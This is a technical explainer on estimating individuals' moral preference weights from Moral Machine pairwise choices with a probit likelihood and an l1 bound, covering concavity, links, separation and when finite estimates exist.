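# Estimating a person's moral preference weights from pairwise choices with a probit model and an ℓ1 bound

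## Moral choices written as features, weights and comparisons

A moral preference weight is a number that measures how strongly one feature of a situation, such as the death of a child, counts for or against an outcome in a particular person's judgement. Few people could state these numbers, so researchers infer them from choices. They show a person pairs of options, record which one the person prefers in each pair, and fit a statistical model to the answers. One such model assumes that people add up weighted features, with some random error, and pick the option with the higher total. Researchers then find the weights that make the recorded answers most probable (maximum likelihood), while keeping the sum of the weights' absolute values under a fixed cap, the ℓ1 bound. This is part of value learning, which aims to have AI systems infer what people care about from their choices and judgements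 instead of from rules written by programmers.

### One dilemma as two lists of numbers

Researchers developed the method around data from the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016 and asks visitors what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid killing someone. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car whose brakes have failed. If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against a "do not cross" signal. If it swerves, it kills its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The visitor clicks on the outcome they find preferable and then sees the next dilemma.

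A statistical model represents each outcome as a feature vector, a list of numbers describing that outcome. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) uses 22 features. One records whether the people who die are passengers or pedestrians, and another records whether they are crossing legally, crossing illegally or under no signal at all. The other 20 count the characters of each type, including babies in strollers, doctors, executives, homeless people, criminals, dogs and cats. A 23rd number, the total count of characters, is the sum of those 20.

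The table shows the dilemma above in numbers, using a simple coding for illustration. Passengers are coded 1 and pedestrians 0. A legal crossing is coded 1, no signal 0 and an illegal crossing −1.

| Feature of those who die | Stay | Swerve | Stay minus swerve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Legality | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Elderly men | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Elderly women | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Men | 0 | 1 | −1 |
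| Women | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Boys | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Each of the other 15 types | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All characters | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The difference vector, v, is the features of the chosen option minus those of the rejected one. The last column shows v for a visitor who wants the car to stay on course, and every sign flips for one who wants it to swerve. The model uses nothing else from the answer. Features with the same value in both options cancel out. Three people die either way, so the total count has no influence on this choice.

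The characters fit the site's rules for an age dilemma, which match each younger person with an older one of the same sex. But the two groups also differ in where they are and in whether they obeyed the signal. A visitor who answers "stay" may care about youth or about passengers, or may think that jaywalkers should bear the risk they took. Identifying the reason requires answers to many dilemmas in which these features vary separately.

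### What the Moral Machine recorded

The site's designers produced that variation with rules given in the supplement to the paper by Awad and colleagues. Each session has 13 dilemmas: two for each of six dimensions (species, social value, gender, age, fitness and the number of characters) and one that is entirely random. In the other twelve, the software also randomises which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one of the groups is in the car, and what the crossing signals show. These rules allow about 26 million different dilemmas, so a visitor almost never sees the same one twice.

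Noothigattu and colleagues worked with 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people. That is an average of 14 answers per person, which is fewer than the number of weights in the model. The number of answers varied because visitors could leave halfway through a session or start another. The site continued to collect decisions, and Awad and colleagues later reported 39.61 million. Their participants were self-selected, and they warn that the sample may not match the population of any country.

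Awad and colleagues pooled respondents' answers to measure how much each attribute shifts the chance that a character is spared. For instance, young characters had a probability of being spared 0.49 higher than old ones. Noothigattu and colleagues used the same data to fit a separate set of weights to each of the 1.3 million people, then averaged those weights.

The model can give a weight only to something in the feature vector, so choosing the features is already a moral and practical decision. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that their choice is open to dispute. The list includes gender and profession, and it is debatable whether these should affect who lives. It leaves out probabilities and degrees of harm because every listed character in the Moral Machine dies for certain. The 22 features also do not record whether a group would die because the car stayed on course or because it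 swerved, although the site varied this. Some visitors may have followed the rule "let the car always go onward", which Awad and colleagues mention as one that a respondent could adopt. The model has no weight for that rule, so it can account for such a person's answers only through other features or chance.

### Utility as a weighted sum

Write β for a person's weights, one number per feature. The model takes the fixed part of the utility of an option x to be

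β·x = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₂₃x₂₃,

where utility means no more than a score that is higher for options the person likes better. Suppose that someone's weights are −0.2 for the victims being passengers, −0.3 for legality, −0.4 for each elderly man, −0.5 for each elderly woman, −0.7 for each man, −0.8 for each woman, −1.0 for each boy, and zero for the total count. Staying on course then scores 0.3 − 0.8 − 0.5 = −1.0. (The 0.3 is positive because the victims were crossing illegally, which this person holds against them.) Swerving scores −0.2 − 0.7 − 0.8 − 1.0 = −2.7. Staying wins by 1.7, and the same 1.7 comes out of multiplying the weights directly by the difference vector, β·v.

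The model has no intercept, the constant that regression models usually include and that belongs to no feature. A constant added to the utility of every option would cancel when one utility is subtracted from the other, so it could not be estimated from any set of answers. A habit of clicking on the left-hand picture would not cancel, because it favours one side of the comparison, but the site swaps the two pictures at random to prevent that bias.

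Linearity is a strong simplification. It means that the fifth death adds exactly as much as the first, and that a boy's death counts the same whether he was in the car or on the crossing. But it gives Noothigattu and colleagues an estimation problem that a computer can solve quickly enough to repeat for more than a million people. It also lets an answer to one dilemma help predict the answer to another, because the same weights apply to both.

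### Where inconsistent answers come from

If people always chose the option with the higher score, a single answer inconsistent with the rest could rule out every possible set of weights. Real answers are often inconsistent. Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, offered a way to account for this. He observed that a person who compares the same two things on different occasions, such as lifted weights, shades of grey or samples of handwriting, does not always give the same verdict. He proposed that each time someone observes a specimen, it produces an impression whose strength fluctuates around a most common value, and the observer prefers whichever specimen makes the stronger impression at that moment. These fluctuations rarely reverse the order of two specimens that are far apart on the scale but often reverse the order of two that are close together, so the distance between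 them can be calculated from the proportion of reversals.

This is the core of what economists and statisticians now call a random utility model, in which each option has a fixed utility plus a random part and the person picks the option with the higher sum. Thurstone laid out five versions with progressively stronger assumptions. In the simplest, Case V, the random parts are independent and have the same spread for every option. Noothigattu and colleagues adopted this version as the "Thurstone-Mosteller process", also named after Frederick Mosteller, who published a least-squares solution for the case of equal spreads in 1951. They gave each option's utility a normally distributed error with variance ½, so the difference between two utilities has variance 1. If one option's fixed utility is higher by β·v, the person chooses it with probability Φ(β·v), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative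 distribution function. This rule is the probit link. For the imaginary visitor above, Φ(1.7) is about 0.96, so the visitor would send the car into the barrier about four times in a hundred because of random error, without any change in values.

Thurstone's procedure has to be modified for the Moral Machine. He assumed that one observer judges each pair often enough to yield a proportion, but a Moral Machine visitor sees a dilemma only once. The linear formula makes up for the missing repetitions by treating answers to different dilemmas as evidence about the same few weights. However, it also turns the normal curve into an assumption that can be false. For a single observer, Thurstone could make the normal curve part of the definition of his scale by stretching the scale until the fluctuations fitted. The scale cannot be stretched this way once utility has to be a weighted sum of fixed features.

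The random part also includes everything that the features leave out, such as a slip of the finger or a considered principle that no feature captures.

### How to read a weight

Thurstone pointed out that the origin of his scale is arbitrary and took the spread of the fluctuations as its unit. Setting the noise variance to ½ likewise fixes the unit for the weights. If a person's weights and the standard deviation of the noise both doubled, every choice probability would stay the same. A weight therefore measures how strongly a feature influences a person's choices relative to that person's own inconsistency. If one visitor's weights are all twice another's, the first may care more about the features or may just answer more consistently, and pairwise choices are not enough to tell which.

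The 23rd number, the total count, is the exact sum of the 20 character counts, so weight can move between the total and the character types without changing any utility. This means the character weights can also be badly misleading when read one at a time. If we change the imaginary visitor's weight on the total from 0 to −0.5 and add 0.5 to the weight on every character type, both options keep their scores of −1.0 and −2.7. But the weight on an elderly man is now +0.1, as if the visitor were mildly pleased by his death. One more elderly man's death still changes the score by −0.4, the sum of the weight on the total (−0.5) and the weight on an elderly man (+0.1).

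These sums can describe trade-offs. With weights of −0.4 for an elderly man and −1.0 for a boy, this visitor would be equally likely to choose an outcome that kills five elderly men or one that kills two boys, other things equal.

Choice probabilities do not convert into trade-offs in the same way. Noothigattu and colleagues make this criticism of parallel work by Freedman and colleagues on kidney exchange, in which 289 online workers compared eight types of patient. Freedman and colleagues gave each type a weight proportional to the probability that a random person would prefer it, and broke ties between allocations by adding up the weights of the patients who would receive a kidney. If people prefer a young patient to an old one with probability 0.9, the weights are in the ratio nine to one, and the sum treats one young patient as equal to nine old ones. The answers do not support that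 trade-off. Someone offered a choice between ten pounds and eleven will take the eleven at least 99 times in 100, but eleven pounds is not worth 99 times as much as ten.

In the probit model, a choice probability of 0.9 corresponds to a gap of about 1.28 between the two utilities, but the gap doesn't determine their ratio. The young patient might count for 1.38 and the old one for 0.10, a ratio of nearly fourteen to one, or they might count for 11.28 and 10, a difference of 13 per cent. Learning the ratio requires varying the number of patients, for instance by asking about one young patient against two old ones. Similarly, the Moral Machine's dilemmas about number put the same characters on both sides and add a few more to one side, so the difference vector isolates what the extra deaths count for.

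Even a perfectly estimated weight describes a judgement that may be mistaken. In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, Thurstone had several hundred students compare the seriousness of crimes, and he remarked that their ranking might be quite wrong by some objective standard. The judgement may also depend on how the question is put. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) ran several studies with a revised design and concluded that the Moral Machine's "trolley-type" format itself drives the apparent wish to treat lives unequally. If they are right, a large weight on age partly reflects the questionnaire, and collecting more answers to the same questionnaire would not reveal the problem.

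### The origin of the estimator

The estimator combines a likelihood from Noothigattu and colleagues (conference version, 2018) with a cap that Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019) added in *Privacy-preserving Crowd-guided AI Decision-making in Ethical Dilemmas*. The likelihood scores any candidate set of weights by how probable it makes one person's answers. The cap requires the absolute values of a person's weights to sum to at most B. Wang and colleagues gave two reasons for the cap. First, without it, some sets of answers have no best weights, because larger weights always fit better. Second, it limits how far a change in one person's answers can move the result. They needed that limit to calculate how much random noise would protect each voter under differential privacy, a formal guarantee that a published result reveals little about any one person's data.

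## The probit likelihood and how it is maximised

Maximum likelihood estimation requires a formula for the probability of each answer the person gave. In the probit model, this probability depends only on the weights and the difference vector. The resulting log-likelihood is concave in the weights, so the best weights are easy to search for.

### From two noisy utilities to one probability

Call the chosen option x and the rejected one z. The model gives them the utilities

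U(x) = β·x + e₁ and U(z) = β·z + e₂,

where e₁ and e₂ are independent normal errors with mean 0 and variance ½. The person chooses x when U(x) is larger than U(z), which is the same as

e₂ − e₁ < β·x − β·z = β·v.

The difference between two independent normal variables is also normal. Here e₂ − e₁ has mean 0 and variance ½ + ½ = 1, because the variances of independent variables add even when one variable is subtracted from the other. So e₂ − e₁ is standard normal, and the probability that it falls below β·v is Φ(β·v), by the definition of Φ. If the fixed utilities are equal, β·v is 0 and each option is chosen with probability ½. The probabilities of the two answers always add up to 1, because Φ(−t) = 1 − Φ(t).

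Now suppose that the person answers n dilemmas, with difference vectors v₁ to vₙ. If the errors in different answers are independent, the probability of the whole set is the product of the separate probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, the log-likelihood:

L(β) = ln Φ(β·v₁) + ln Φ(β·v₂) + … + ln Φ(β·vₙ).

Noothigattu et al. and Wang et al. both start from this likelihood function. Its assumption that a visitor's answers are independent of each other can fail. For example, a visitor who has sacrificed the passengers three times in a row might spare them the fourth time to even things up.

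Each term of L would be 0 if the model predicted the person's answer with certainty, and is negative otherwise. If all the weights are zero, the model gives every answer a probability of ½, so each term is ln ½, or about −0.693.

### Why a hill-climbing search works

L is concave, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere, like a dome. Noothigattu and colleagues derive this from a known property of the normal distribution, that ln Φ is concave, and the property takes only a few lines to check. Let φ be the standard normal density and write

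λ(t) = φ(t)/Φ(t).

The slope of ln Φ at t is λ(t), which changes at the rate −λ(t)·(t + λ(t)). Since λ(t) is positive, ln Φ is concave if t + λ(t) is always positive. This holds because −λ(t) is the mean of a standard normal variable restricted to values below t, so it must be less than t. Replacing t with β·v, which is linear in β, and summing the terms both preserve concavity, so the log-likelihood is concave in β.

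The probit log-likelihood is concave in the weights, so if no small change to the weights improves the fit, no large change does either. A computer can therefore start from any set of weights and repeatedly adjust them to improve the fit.

Although L is concave, more than one set of weights can maximise it. L can be flat in some directions, and with the Moral Machine coding it always is, because moving weight between the total count and the 20 character counts leaves every utility unchanged. Short sessions add more flat directions. An average visitor gives 14 answers, which can constrain at most 14 of the 23 dimensions in which the weights can vary, so at least nine directions make no difference to L. L may also keep rising without reaching a maximum, which is the problem that led Wang and colleagues to impose the cap.

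### The gradient, and why surprising answers count most

The gradient of L, which gives the direction of steepest improvement, is

∇L(β) = λ(β·v₁)v₁ + λ(β·v₂)v₂ + … + λ(β·vₙ)vₙ.

Each answer moves the weights along its own difference vector, in the direction that would make the answer more probable, and λ determines how strong the effect is. For the imaginary visitor of the previous section, staying on course had an advantage of 1.7. If this visitor answers "stay", the answer has little effect, because λ(1.7) is about 0.10. If the visitor answers "swerve", λ(−1.7) is about 2.11, so the effect is more than twenty times as strong.

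The likelihood is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to the person's answers, so changing one probability changes the likelihood by the same proportion. Raising a probability from 0.02 to 0.04 doubles the likelihood, while raising one from 0.96 to 0.98 increases it by only about two per cent. Maximising the likelihood therefore rewards making an unlikely answer slightly less unlikely far more than making a likely answer even more likely.

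### A worked example with twenty answers

Suppose that a person compares ten pairs that differ by one unit on feature 1 and on nothing else, and favours the option with more of feature 1 in eight of them. Ten other pairs differ by one unit on feature 2 only, and the person favours the option with more of it in six. The difference vectors are (1, 0) eight times, (−1, 0) twice, (0, 1) six times and (0, −1) four times, so

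L(β) = 8 ln Φ(β₁) + 2 ln Φ(−β₁) + 6 ln Φ(β₂) + 4 ln Φ(−β₂).

No pair involves both features, so the likelihood can be maximised separately for each weight. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to β₁ is 8λ(β₁) − 2λ(−β₁). Setting it to zero gives Φ(β₁) = 8/10, and the normal table gives β₁ = 0.842. Similarly, Φ(β₂) = 6/10 gives β₂ = 0.253. At β₁ = 0.842, each of the eight expected answers contributes 0.35 to the slope and each of the two unexpected ones contributes −1.40, so the totals of 2.8 and −2.8 cancel.

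Real dilemmas vary many features at once, and then no table gives the answer directly. A common method is Newton's, which fits a parabola to L at the current weights and jumps to the top of the parabola. Start from weights of zero:

1. Every answer has probability ½ and a pull of λ(0) = 0.798. The slope is 0.798 × (8 − 2) = 4.79 for feature 1 and 0.798 × (6 − 4) = 1.60 for feature 2.
2. The curvature is λ(0)² = 0.637 per answer, or 6.37 for each set of ten.
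3. Dividing slope by curvature gives the new weights, 4.79/6.37 = 0.752 and 1.60/6.37 = 0.251.

A second step takes β₁ to 0.840, and a third to 0.842. With more features, the curvature becomes a matrix, so each step requires solving a system of linear equations instead of dividing. A practical program also needs a routine that computes ln Φ directly, because double-precision arithmetic rounds Φ(t) to zero when t is below about −38, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

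The fitted weights can be used to predict the person's answer to a new question. For example, if one option has an extra unit of feature 1 and the other has an extra unit of feature 2, the difference vector for choosing the first is (1, −1). The gap in utility is 0.842 − 0.253, which is 0.588 when computed from the unrounded weights, so the predicted probability that the person chooses the first option is Φ(0.588), about 0.72.

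Twenty answers are too few to estimate that figure precisely. The curvature of L at its maximum gives approximate standard errors of 0.45 for the first weight and 0.40 for the second, and the gap of 0.588 has a standard error of 0.60. The predicted probability is 0.49 if the gap is one standard error smaller and 0.88 if it is one standard error larger.

### What fixes the length of the weight vector

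The value of ½ for the error variance is a convention, and the length of β depends on it. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) gives Thurstone's formula with a separate variance for each option. If option i has mean utility uᵢ and variance σᵢ², it beats option j with probability

Φ((uᵢ − uⱼ)/√(σᵢ² + σⱼ²)).

If every option has the same variance σ², the choice probability becomes Φ(β·v/(σ√2)). Only the ratio β/(σ√2) can be estimated from the answers, and setting σ² = ½ makes the denominator 1.

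Suppose the person in the example answers again when tired, caring about both features as much as before but making errors twice as large. The person would now favour feature 1 about 66 per cent of the time instead of 80, and feature 2 about 55 per cent instead of 60. With enough answers, the fitted weights would be about 0.42 and 0.13, half their earlier values. Their ratio would stay at 3.3, so the person would still trade one feature for the other at the same rate.

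The logit link replaces Φ with the logistic function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) and has the same ambiguity. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives it as σ(μ/s), where μ is the mean difference in quality and s is the noise scale. In *Sign-SZPO*, a paper on training AI systems from comparisons, Zhang and Ying (2025) multiply the utility difference by a constant, which they interpret as the judge's expertise.

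A long weight vector can reasonably be read as a sign of expertise when there is a right answer for the judge to detect. In moral questions, it shows only that the person's answers closely fit one weighted sum. Someone who rushes through the survey by nearly always saving the larger group will get a large weight on the number of people saved, while someone who agonises over each dilemma and decides similar cases differently will get small weights, however much they care about the outcome.

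If the error variance differs between options, perhaps because crowded scenes are harder to judge than simple ones, rescaling all the weights by a single constant cannot correct for it. The fitted weights then have the wrong ratios as well as the wrong overall scale.

### How the probit and logit links differ

Both links follow from a random utility model, but with different error distributions. Noothigattu and colleagues describe the alternative as a Plackett-Luce process, in which each utility has an error from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed distribution for modelling extreme values. The difference between two independent Gumbel errors of equal scale follows a logistic distribution, which gives the Bradley-Terry model for pairs. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training AI systems from human judgements, this model underlies the standard reward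 model, which developers also fit by maximum likelihood.

The logistic curve is wider than the probit curve, so logit weights are larger. Multiplying a probit weight by about 1.7 gives a rough logit equivalent, and after this rescaling the two curves never differ by more than about one percentage point. In the twenty-answer example, the logit weights are ln(8/2) = 1.386 and ln(6/4) = 0.405, which are 1.65 and 1.60 times the probit weights. The ratio of the two weights is 3.4 in the logit model and 3.3 in the probit model. The predicted probability that feature 1 wins the direct trade-off is 0.727 with logit and 0.722 with probit. Telling which curve fits better would take thousands of answers, so a Moral Machine session is too short for the comparison.

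In the tails, however, the normal curve falls much faster than the logistic one, as the table shows. The table's logit columns use a scaling factor of 1.7.

| Utility gap in favour of the answer given | Probability, probit | Probability, logit | Pull, probit | Pull, logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.977 | 0.968 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.846 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
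| −1 | 0.159 | 0.154 | 1.53 | 1.44 |
| −2 | 0.023 | 0.032 | 2.37 | 1.65 |
| −5 | 0.0000003 | 0.0002 | 5.19 | 1.70 |

The pull of a surprising answer levels off at 1.7 under the logit link but keeps growing roughly in line with the gap under the probit link. One careless click on an easy question can therefore distort a probit fit much more than a logit fit. Suppose a person answers 100 dilemmas in which one option kills one more person than the other, and spares the extra life in 90 of them. Both models reproduce the 90 per cent. If the person then clicks on the wrong picture in a single added dilemma with a gap of five lives, the refitted logit model predicts that they save the extra life 85 per cent of the time, while the refitted probit model predicts 78 per cent.

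The tails also matter when someone uses the weights to predict choices far from those in the data. If a person favours each of three features nine times in ten when it appears alone, the logit model predicts one contrary choice in 730 when all three point the same way, while the probit model predicts about one in 16,500. Both figures are extrapolations that the original answers do little to support.

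The main argument for the probit link is convenience. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), which presents a method for matching users with language models, prefers it because it follows from normally distributed utilities and combines easily with Gaussian process priors, a Bayesian way of expressing uncertainty about an unknown function. It also regards Bradley-Terry models as particularly effective for finding the best-fitting values by optimisation. Noothigattu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues fit their models by optimisation, so the Bayesian argument about Gaussian process priors gives them no reason to prefer probit. The logit log-likelihood is also concave, and either link would work for estimating each person's weights separately from a few careful answers.

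### What happens when the link is wrong

Human choices may follow neither curve. In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus (2025) used simulations to measure how much assuming the wrong link harms the results, changing the link while keeping the true rewards fixed. He compared several training methods, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), which is widely used to train language models on pairwise preferences and assumes the logit link. The simulated preferences came from an equal mixture of two logistic curves, one shifted left by s and the other shifted right by s. With s = 0 the mixture is an ordinary logistic curve. With s = 1.5, the largest shift he tried, it is almost flat in the middle. At that shift, the better of two options is chosen only 56 per cent of the time when their rewards differ by 1, compared with 98 per cent at s = 0. When their rewards differ by 2,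 it is chosen 94 per cent of the time.

Kallus ran each simulation 1,000 times, using 1,000 preference pairs each time. All the methods did well when the link was logistic. As s grew, the policies trained with DPO earned less and less reward. An alternative that estimated the shape of the link from the data along with everything else did best at every value of s. A second experiment trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on simulated preferences for 5,000 prompts and showed the same pattern, although Kallus advises reading it qualitatively because it had only four replications. Neither experiment used human choices, so they show how much a wrong link can reduce reward, but not how wrong the usual links are.

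Switching from logit to probit would not have helped, because the two curves nearly coincide after rescaling and the mixture at s = 1.5 is far from both. A curve of this kind can arise from a plausible survey habit, in which a visitor adds a fixed bonus to whichever picture is on the left. The Moral Machine places the pictures at random, so each outcome gets the bonus half the time, and the average choice probability is an equal mixture of two curves shifted in opposite directions. Even with random placement, the habit makes the link flatter in the middle than the model assumes.

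Estimating the link from the data avoids this problem, but in Kallus's derivation the data then can't determine the scale of the reward, because the unknown link absorbs it. With a linear utility, only the ratios of the weights could be recovered, which are enough for trade-offs but not for choice probabilities. Zhang and Ying also leave the link unknown, though they require it to be smooth, symmetric and increasing. Their algorithm needs many comparisons between the same two policies and takes a majority vote on which is better. A visitor who answers 14 different dilemmas once each provides too little data for either approach, so estimating that person's weights requires assuming a link.

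No link of this form can reproduce cyclic preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with four responses, a, b, c and d, in which the true log-odds, averaged over pairs from different groups, favour the group a and b over the group c and d. Yet the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives a and b a lower mean reward than c and d. The paper presents this as a failure of the logistic link, but the preferences in the example are also cyclic. Response b beats d with probability 0.98, d beats c with probability 0.944, and c beats b with probability 0.644. No fixed utilities can put b above d, d above c and c above b, so a probit model would also get at least one of these preferences the wrong way round.

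Pooling different people's answers causes a similar failure. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, call the correct model of how people generate preferences "essentially an empirical question". They simulated one annotator who likes iced coffee and another who likes it hot, and pooled the answers without recording who gave which. A model that assumed a single annotator learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither wanted. The probit estimator avoids this error at the fitting stage because it gives each person a separate β.

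## When no finite weights maximise the likelihood

Suppose the person in the twenty-answer example had favoured feature 1 in all ten of the pairs that tested it, instead of eight. The log-likelihood for that feature would be 10 ln Φ(β₁), with no term that falls as β₁ grows. It is −1.73 at a weight of 1, −0.23 at 2 and −0.014 at 3, and it keeps rising towards 0 without reaching it. A larger weight always fits better, so there is no maximum likelihood estimate.

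A program will still report a finite weight. Starting from zero, Newton's method moves the weight to 1.25, 1.94, 2.44, 2.85 and so on. The steps shrink, but the weight never converges. If the program stops once a step improves L by less than 0.0001, it reports a weight of about 4.5. With a tolerance of 0.00000001, it reports about 6.2. Both weights predict the ten answers almost perfectly, but the second is more than a third larger. If weights are then averaged across people, as Noothigattu and colleagues did, the tolerance determines how much this person influences the average.

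A weight that grows without limit does not show that the person treats feature 1 as an absolute rule either. Someone with a true weight of 1.5 favours the feature 93 per cent of the time, and so has an even chance of favouring it in all ten such pairs.

### Separation

The same thing can happen when no single feature explains all the answers. Let g be a vector with one number per feature, such that g·vᵢ is at least 0 for every answer and greater than 0 for at least one. With g as the weights, every chosen option scores at least as high as the rejected one, and at least one scores higher. Statisticians call g a separating vector and say the answers are separated.

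Separation rules out a finite maximum. Take any weights β and add k times g, where k is positive. The log-likelihood becomes

L(β + kg) = ln Φ(β·v₁ + k g·v₁) + … + ln Φ(β·vₙ + k g·vₙ).

Φ is increasing, no g·vᵢ is negative and at least one is positive, so no term falls and at least one rises. The new weights therefore fit better than β. Since β could be any finite weights, no finite weights maximise the likelihood. Correia, Guimarães and Zylkin (2019), in *Verifying the existence of maximum likelihood estimates for generalized linear models*, use the same argument for a wide class of models, including probit and logit.

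Wang and colleagues argue only the special case in which every difference vector is positive. They point out that if some weights were the best for such answers, doubling them would fit better still. On the Moral Machine, a visitor would have to choose the outcome that killed more characters of all 20 types every time, which is impossible in a dilemma with equal numbers on both sides. Their example is therefore almost irrelevant to the data they wanted to protect, although the problem it illustrates is very common there. The problem depends only on whether some g agrees with the answers, whatever the signs of the features.

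When g·vᵢ is positive for every answer, the separation is complete, and L can get arbitrarily close to 0. When some of these values are zero and the rest are positive, the separation is quasi-complete. Suppose the person favours feature 1 in ten pairs out of ten and feature 2 in six out of ten, as before. Then g = (1, 0) separates the answers. The weight on feature 1 grows without limit, the weight on feature 2 settles at 0.253, and L approaches −6.73. The rate at which the person would trade one feature for the other has no finite estimate either, even though the answers about feature 2 are mixed.

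### When a finite maximum exists

Conversely, if the answers are not separated and the difference vectors span the feature space, exactly one set of weights maximises the likelihood. The vectors span the space when no nonzero direction g gives g·vᵢ = 0 for every answer.

If we move from any weights in any direction g, at least one g·vᵢ is non-zero because the vectors span the space. At least one must also be negative, since otherwise g would separate the answers. The term for that answer falls without limit as we keep moving, and the other terms cannot offset it because none of them can exceed 0. So L eventually falls in every direction, and since L is concave, it has a maximum at finite weights. The maximum is also unique. Because ln Φ is strictly concave, any two maxima would have to give the same β·vᵢ for every answer, and since the vectors span the space, their weights would have to be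 the same.

In 1981, Silvapulle published necessary and sufficient conditions for finite maximum likelihood estimates to exist in probit and logit models of this kind. Albert and Anderson (1984) gave the geometric version for logit, distinguishing complete from quasi-complete separation. According to Tang and Ye (2019), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate*, Lesaffre and Kaufmann later found that the same condition applies to probit and to any other link for which the logarithms of both choice probabilities are concave. Switching from probit to logit therefore doesn't remove separation. Speckman, Lee and Sun (2009), in *Existence of the MLE and Propriety of Posteriors*, derived conditions for choices among more than two options.

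### Why one session is rarely enough

Vectors are linearly independent if none of them is a weighted sum of the others. If a person's difference vectors are independent, the equations

g·v₁ = 1, g·v₂ = 1, …, g·vₙ = 1

always have a solution, and any solution is a separating vector. Changing an answer only reverses the sign of its difference vector, which leaves the vectors independent. Separation is then certain whatever the person answers, even if they toss a coin each time.

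Two dilemmas might have difference vectors (2, −1) and (−1, 1). The vector g = (2, 3) has a positive dot product with each, so it fits both answers. If the person reverses their answer to the second dilemma, its vector becomes (1, −1), and g = (0, −1) fits both answers.

The difference vectors can be linearly independent only if there are no more comparisons than features. The Moral Machine coding has 23 features, but one of them is the sum of 20 others, so at most 22 difference vectors can be independent. The average visitor, with 14 answers, is well within that limit.

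The site generates dilemmas at random, so their difference vectors may be linearly dependent, and two may even be identical. But dependence alone does not prevent separation. By Stiemke's lemma, there is no separation only if one can multiply each difference vector by some positive number so that the results add up to zero. This is impossible if a character type differs between the two outcomes in only one dilemma, because no other answer can cancel that entry. It is also impossible if a type differs in several dilemmas and the visitor always decides the same way about it. With 20 character types and 13 dilemmas in a session, at least one of these probably happens to most people who play once.

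Noothigattu and colleagues nevertheless report learning weights for all 1.3 million voters. They describe their method without mentioning a bound, penalty or solver, even in the appendix, and do not report how many voters had independent difference vectors. Any finite weights they obtained for a voter with separated answers were not maximum likelihood estimates. Those weights may depend on where the optimiser started and when it stopped, or on a penalty they did not report.

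### How many answers it takes

Cover (1965) found a formula for how often random answers are separable. Each comparison divides the space of possible weights in two, along a flat boundary where the options tie. Together, n comparisons cut the space into cells, and each cell corresponds to one pattern of answers that some weights reproduce without error. Write C(n, d) for the number of cells with d features. The boundary of a further comparison splits every cell it passes through. It has one dimension fewer than the whole space, so it passes through C(n, d − 1) cells, and

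C(n + 1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d − 1).

A single comparison makes two cells. Building up from there gives

C(n, d) = 2 × [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d−1)].

The formula assumes that every set of d or fewer difference vectors is linearly independent. If the person tosses a coin for each answer, all 2ⁿ patterns are equally likely, so the probability of complete separation is C(n, d)/2ⁿ. With 20 comparisons and 10 features, the sum in brackets includes exactly half of the binomial coefficients for 19, so the probability is one half. With the same 10 features, it is 95 per cent for 14 comparisons and 3 per cent for 30.

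A finite estimate requires more answers from someone with real preferences than from someone who tosses a coin. In *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (2018), Candès and Sur studied logistic regression with normally distributed features, letting the numbers of features and observations grow in proportion. They proved that the ratio of features to observations, d/n, has a threshold below which the estimate almost always exists and above which it almost never does. For coin tosses the threshold is one half, as in Cover's formula, and it falls towards zero as the answers depend more strongly on the features. In simulations with 50 data sets of 4,000 observations for each combination of settings, the boundary closely matched the predicted one.

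Tang and Ye extended the result to probit and to a broader family of feature distributions. With no intercept, the threshold is the smallest value, over all numbers t, of

E[max(tV − Z, 0)²],

where V is the gap in fixed utility in favour of the chosen option, divided by the standard deviation of such gaps across dilemmas, and Z is an independent standard normal variable. Working this out for the probit link and normally distributed features gives the thresholds in the table. The last two columns show the number of comparisons at which a person reaches the threshold.

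| Answers that agree with the person's fixed utilities | Threshold for d/n | Comparisons, 10 features | Comparisons, 22 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (coin tosses) | 0.50 | 20 | 44 |
| 75% | 0.37 | 27 | 59 |
| 85% | 0.24 | 41 | 91 |
| 94% | 0.10 | 96 | 211 |

The more consistent a person is, the more questions the method needs, because the weights stay finite only if some answers contradict each other. A Moral Machine visitor whose answers agree with their fixed utilities 85 per cent of the time would need about seven sessions to reach the threshold, and one at 94 per cent would need about sixteen. These figures are rough because the site's features are small whole numbers with many zeros, not normal variables, and because with so few answers the shift from almost never having finite weights to almost always having them is gradual.

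The last row also describes the simulation Noothigattu and colleagues used to test their learning step. They drew each option's ten features from standard normal distributions and each voter's weights from normal distributions with variance 1 and means between −1 and 1. The utility gaps then have a standard deviation of about 5.2, which corresponds to 94 per cent agreement. At 30 comparisons per voter, one of the settings they report, nearly all the simulated voters should have had separable answers. At 100 comparisons, the voters would have been barely past the threshold. So the lack of a maximum affects the simulation as well as the real data.

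### Collinearity is a different problem

The total character count causes a different problem, perfect collinearity, which makes L flat along one direction. L can still have a maximum, but if it does, a whole line of weight vectors attains it.

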